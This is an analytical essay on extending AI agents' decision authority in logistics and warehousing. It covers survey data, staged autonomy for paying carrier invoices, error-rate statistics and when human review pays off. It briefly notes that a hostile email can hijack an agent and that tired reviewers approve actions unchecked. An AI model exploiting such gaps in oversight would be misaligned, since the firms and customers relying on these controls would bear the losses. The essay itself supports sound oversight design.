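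Uber Freight wants to let agents do more. Its *Logistics AI* (2025) assigns them to "automate the basics" and predicts that they will move from supporting the execution of shipments to "truly running it".

The best-documented deployment for warehouses is C.H. Robinson's software for loading-dock appointments, which covers 42,000 locations. A mistake can leave a driver waiting outside or a dock crew with nothing to unload. Staff set up a separate model for each location, which limits how many locations one bad setting can affect.

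Companies have published less about operations inside the warehouse. MIT's logistics research centre, CTL, and the Spanish company Mecalux have built an AI simulator, a planning tool that optimises stock across several warehouses. They list replenishment inside the warehouse and the placement of goods on shelves as future work.

In November 2026, the same two organisations published a survey on warehouse automation of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. According to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*, 57% of companies expect that by 2028 AI will be making or carrying out over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own. The article's headline states this expectation as fact, while Peachey's (2026) *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* is more careful. Mecalux sells warehouse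 technology and would gain if the expectation came true. The survey's use of "AI" also covers more than language models.

The survey's questions about the present are more useful. Respondents reported which decisions their agents may already make without a person's approval.

| Decision | Share of agent deployments that allow it without approval |
|---|---|
| Moving stock | 51% |
| Correcting data | 42% |
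| Making commitments to customers | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

Companies seem to be most cautious where actions are hardest to reverse, except in data correction. A wrong correction does no immediate harm, but every later check that reads the record may then pass a bad order. I would give models less freedom to correct data than to make commitments to customers.

 Firms that allow it should at least keep the old value and log the change.

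There is less evidence of results. Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81% of their agent deployments, but had documented significant gains in only 36%. About three in four AI applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Firms with strictly enforced rules for AI were about twice as likely to have documented gains from agents (46% versus 23%), though well-run firms may simply be more likely to have both.

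### Extending authority in steps

Most of these companies extend authority gradually. C.H. Robinson's agents began quoting ocean freight in 2025, starting with small shipments for US and Canadian customers. The company says they now also quote full containers and air cargo, serve several more regions and are on trial in China. In customs work, the agents sort documents and extract data, while the company's customs brokers still handle validation and compliance. C.H. Robinson publishes the date of each expansion but not the results that justified it.

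AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly suggests sorting actions by impact and reversibility into three groups: those the agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying someone, and those that wait for approval. It warns that sending every action to a person leads people to approve actions without properly reviewing them.

The table shows how a firm might apply this to carriers' invoices for waiting time. The numbers are illustrative.

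| Stage | What the model may do | What justifies the next stage | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record a decision that nobody carries out | Fewer costly errors than staff on 3,000 invoices, including a busy season | Nothing to reverse |
| Drafts | Prepare each payment for approval | Few corrections, from reviewers who also catch planted errors | A clear rise in corrections |
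| Small payments | Trigger payments up to $200 each and $5,000 a day, after checks | Random audits show that errors cost less than review would | One payment to a wrong account, or losses above a set limit |
| Larger payments | The same, up to $1,000 each | No further stage planned | The same events, or a new model version that hasn't passed the old cases |

The error count should include proposals that the checks blocked. If the firm counts only wrong payments, a model could get much worse without the count rising, until it made a kind of mistake the checks don't cover. Software should also move the model back a stage automatically, because the manager who championed the project may be slow to do it. Somebody still has to know how to process the invoices by hand.

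A clean record proves less than people expect. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below $p$ only if

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

It takes about 3,000 invoices processed without an error to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new model version or a port closure makes the earlier cases less relevant.

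### Three positions

There is a case for keeping the separation even if models are good at the job. Firms stop even excellent buyers from approving their own invoices, because somebody might bribe, deceive or impersonate the buyer. A model needs the same limit, since a hostile email can hijack it, and one faulty model can repeat a mistake on thousands of loads in a morning. Better performance on ordinary loads doesn't remove either danger. These dangers are a good reason to keep some limits outside the model's control, but a weaker reason to keep today's limits forever, because firms do raise a buyer's spending limit after a few good years.

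Supporters of loosening task by task would treat the model like that buyer. A firm that never loosens wastes reviewers' time on safe work and tires them before the dangerous cases arrive. Microsoft's planners could tolerate about one wrong answer in ten because those answers moved no servers, but a payment tool needs a far better record. The weakness of this approach is that tasks interact. In the Beer Game, each agent chose only one number, yet small errors still grew along the chain. Commercial pressure also pushes firms mostly towards giving models more authority, so even a firm that loosens controls well may be bad at restoring them.

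The most ambitious position is to let agents run whole processes, and C.H. Robinson argues for it. Its strategy chief, Arun Rajan, says in the 2026 release that software outside the supply chain relies on someone else to act on its advice and to learn whether the action worked. A system that acts and sees the result can improve faster. Agents are also faster than people at quoting. Fortune (2026) reports Bozeman's figures that staff took up to 20 minutes per quote and handled only 60% of requests, while the agent handles all of them in about 30 seconds. For the other 40%, the alternative to an imperfect quote may have been no quote. Human review also doesn't always improve decisions. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and the car-parts buyers' overrides reduced profits overall.

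C.H. Robinson's example supports only part of that position. Its quoting agent answers in half a minute even though it takes the price from a separate engine, so quotes were slow because people had to read emails, not because the layers were separate. A firm can therefore remove the approver from a task and keep the checks, limits and separate credentials, which add little delay.

### Where they part

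Much of the remaining disagreement is about when a person's review is worth having. If a share $e$ of proposals is still wrong after the checks, reviewers stop a share $r$ of those, a mistake costs $L$ on average, a review costs $c$ and the delay costs $d$, then review pays for itself when

$$r\,e\,L > c + d$$

The figures below are invented, with reviewers who stop half of the mistakes.

| Action | Error rate after checks | Cost of a mistake | Loss prevented per review | Cost of review and delay |
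|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a price for one load | 1 in 100 | $150 | $0.75 | $6 |
| Change a carrier's bank details | 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $100 | $2 |
| Hire an unfamiliar carrier, if errors are rarer | 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $25 | $30 |
| Hire an unfamiliar carrier, if errors are more common | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $250 | $30 |

All three sides could probably agree about the first two rows. Delay matters a lot for a quote, because the customer may buy from whoever answers first, but a change of bank details can wait until tomorrow.

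The answer also depends on how well reviewers catch mistakes. If tired reviewers stop only 5% of mistakes instead of half, each review of an unfamiliar carrier prevents between $2.50 and $25 of losses, and review costs more than it saves in either case. Supporters of full autonomy would then drop the reviewer, while supporters of separation would fix the review queue or add a check that uses different information.

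An average also understates the harm from rare large losses. A broker with $1 million in the bank can't survive a $5 million judgment, however unlikely, so it should pay more for protection than the formula implies. Insurance covers some of the loss, up to the policy's limit.

The last two rows differ only in the error rate, and a small firm may never find out which one applies. Showing that errors are rarer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 loads without an error. A broker with 200 loads a day would need six years of working days, and would have changed models many times by then. C.H. Robinson handles about 100,000 shipments a day across all its businesses, so it could reach 300,000 in three days. The biggest companies can therefore justify more autonomy than their smaller rivals can, even with the same model.

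A large number of decisions doesn't help a firm judge a model when the results arrive late. A firm learns of a wrong appointment within days, but the Supreme Court ruled in the Montgomery case more than eight years after the crash. For choosing carriers, a firm has to measure something earlier, such as how often the model proposes a carrier with a conditional safety rating.
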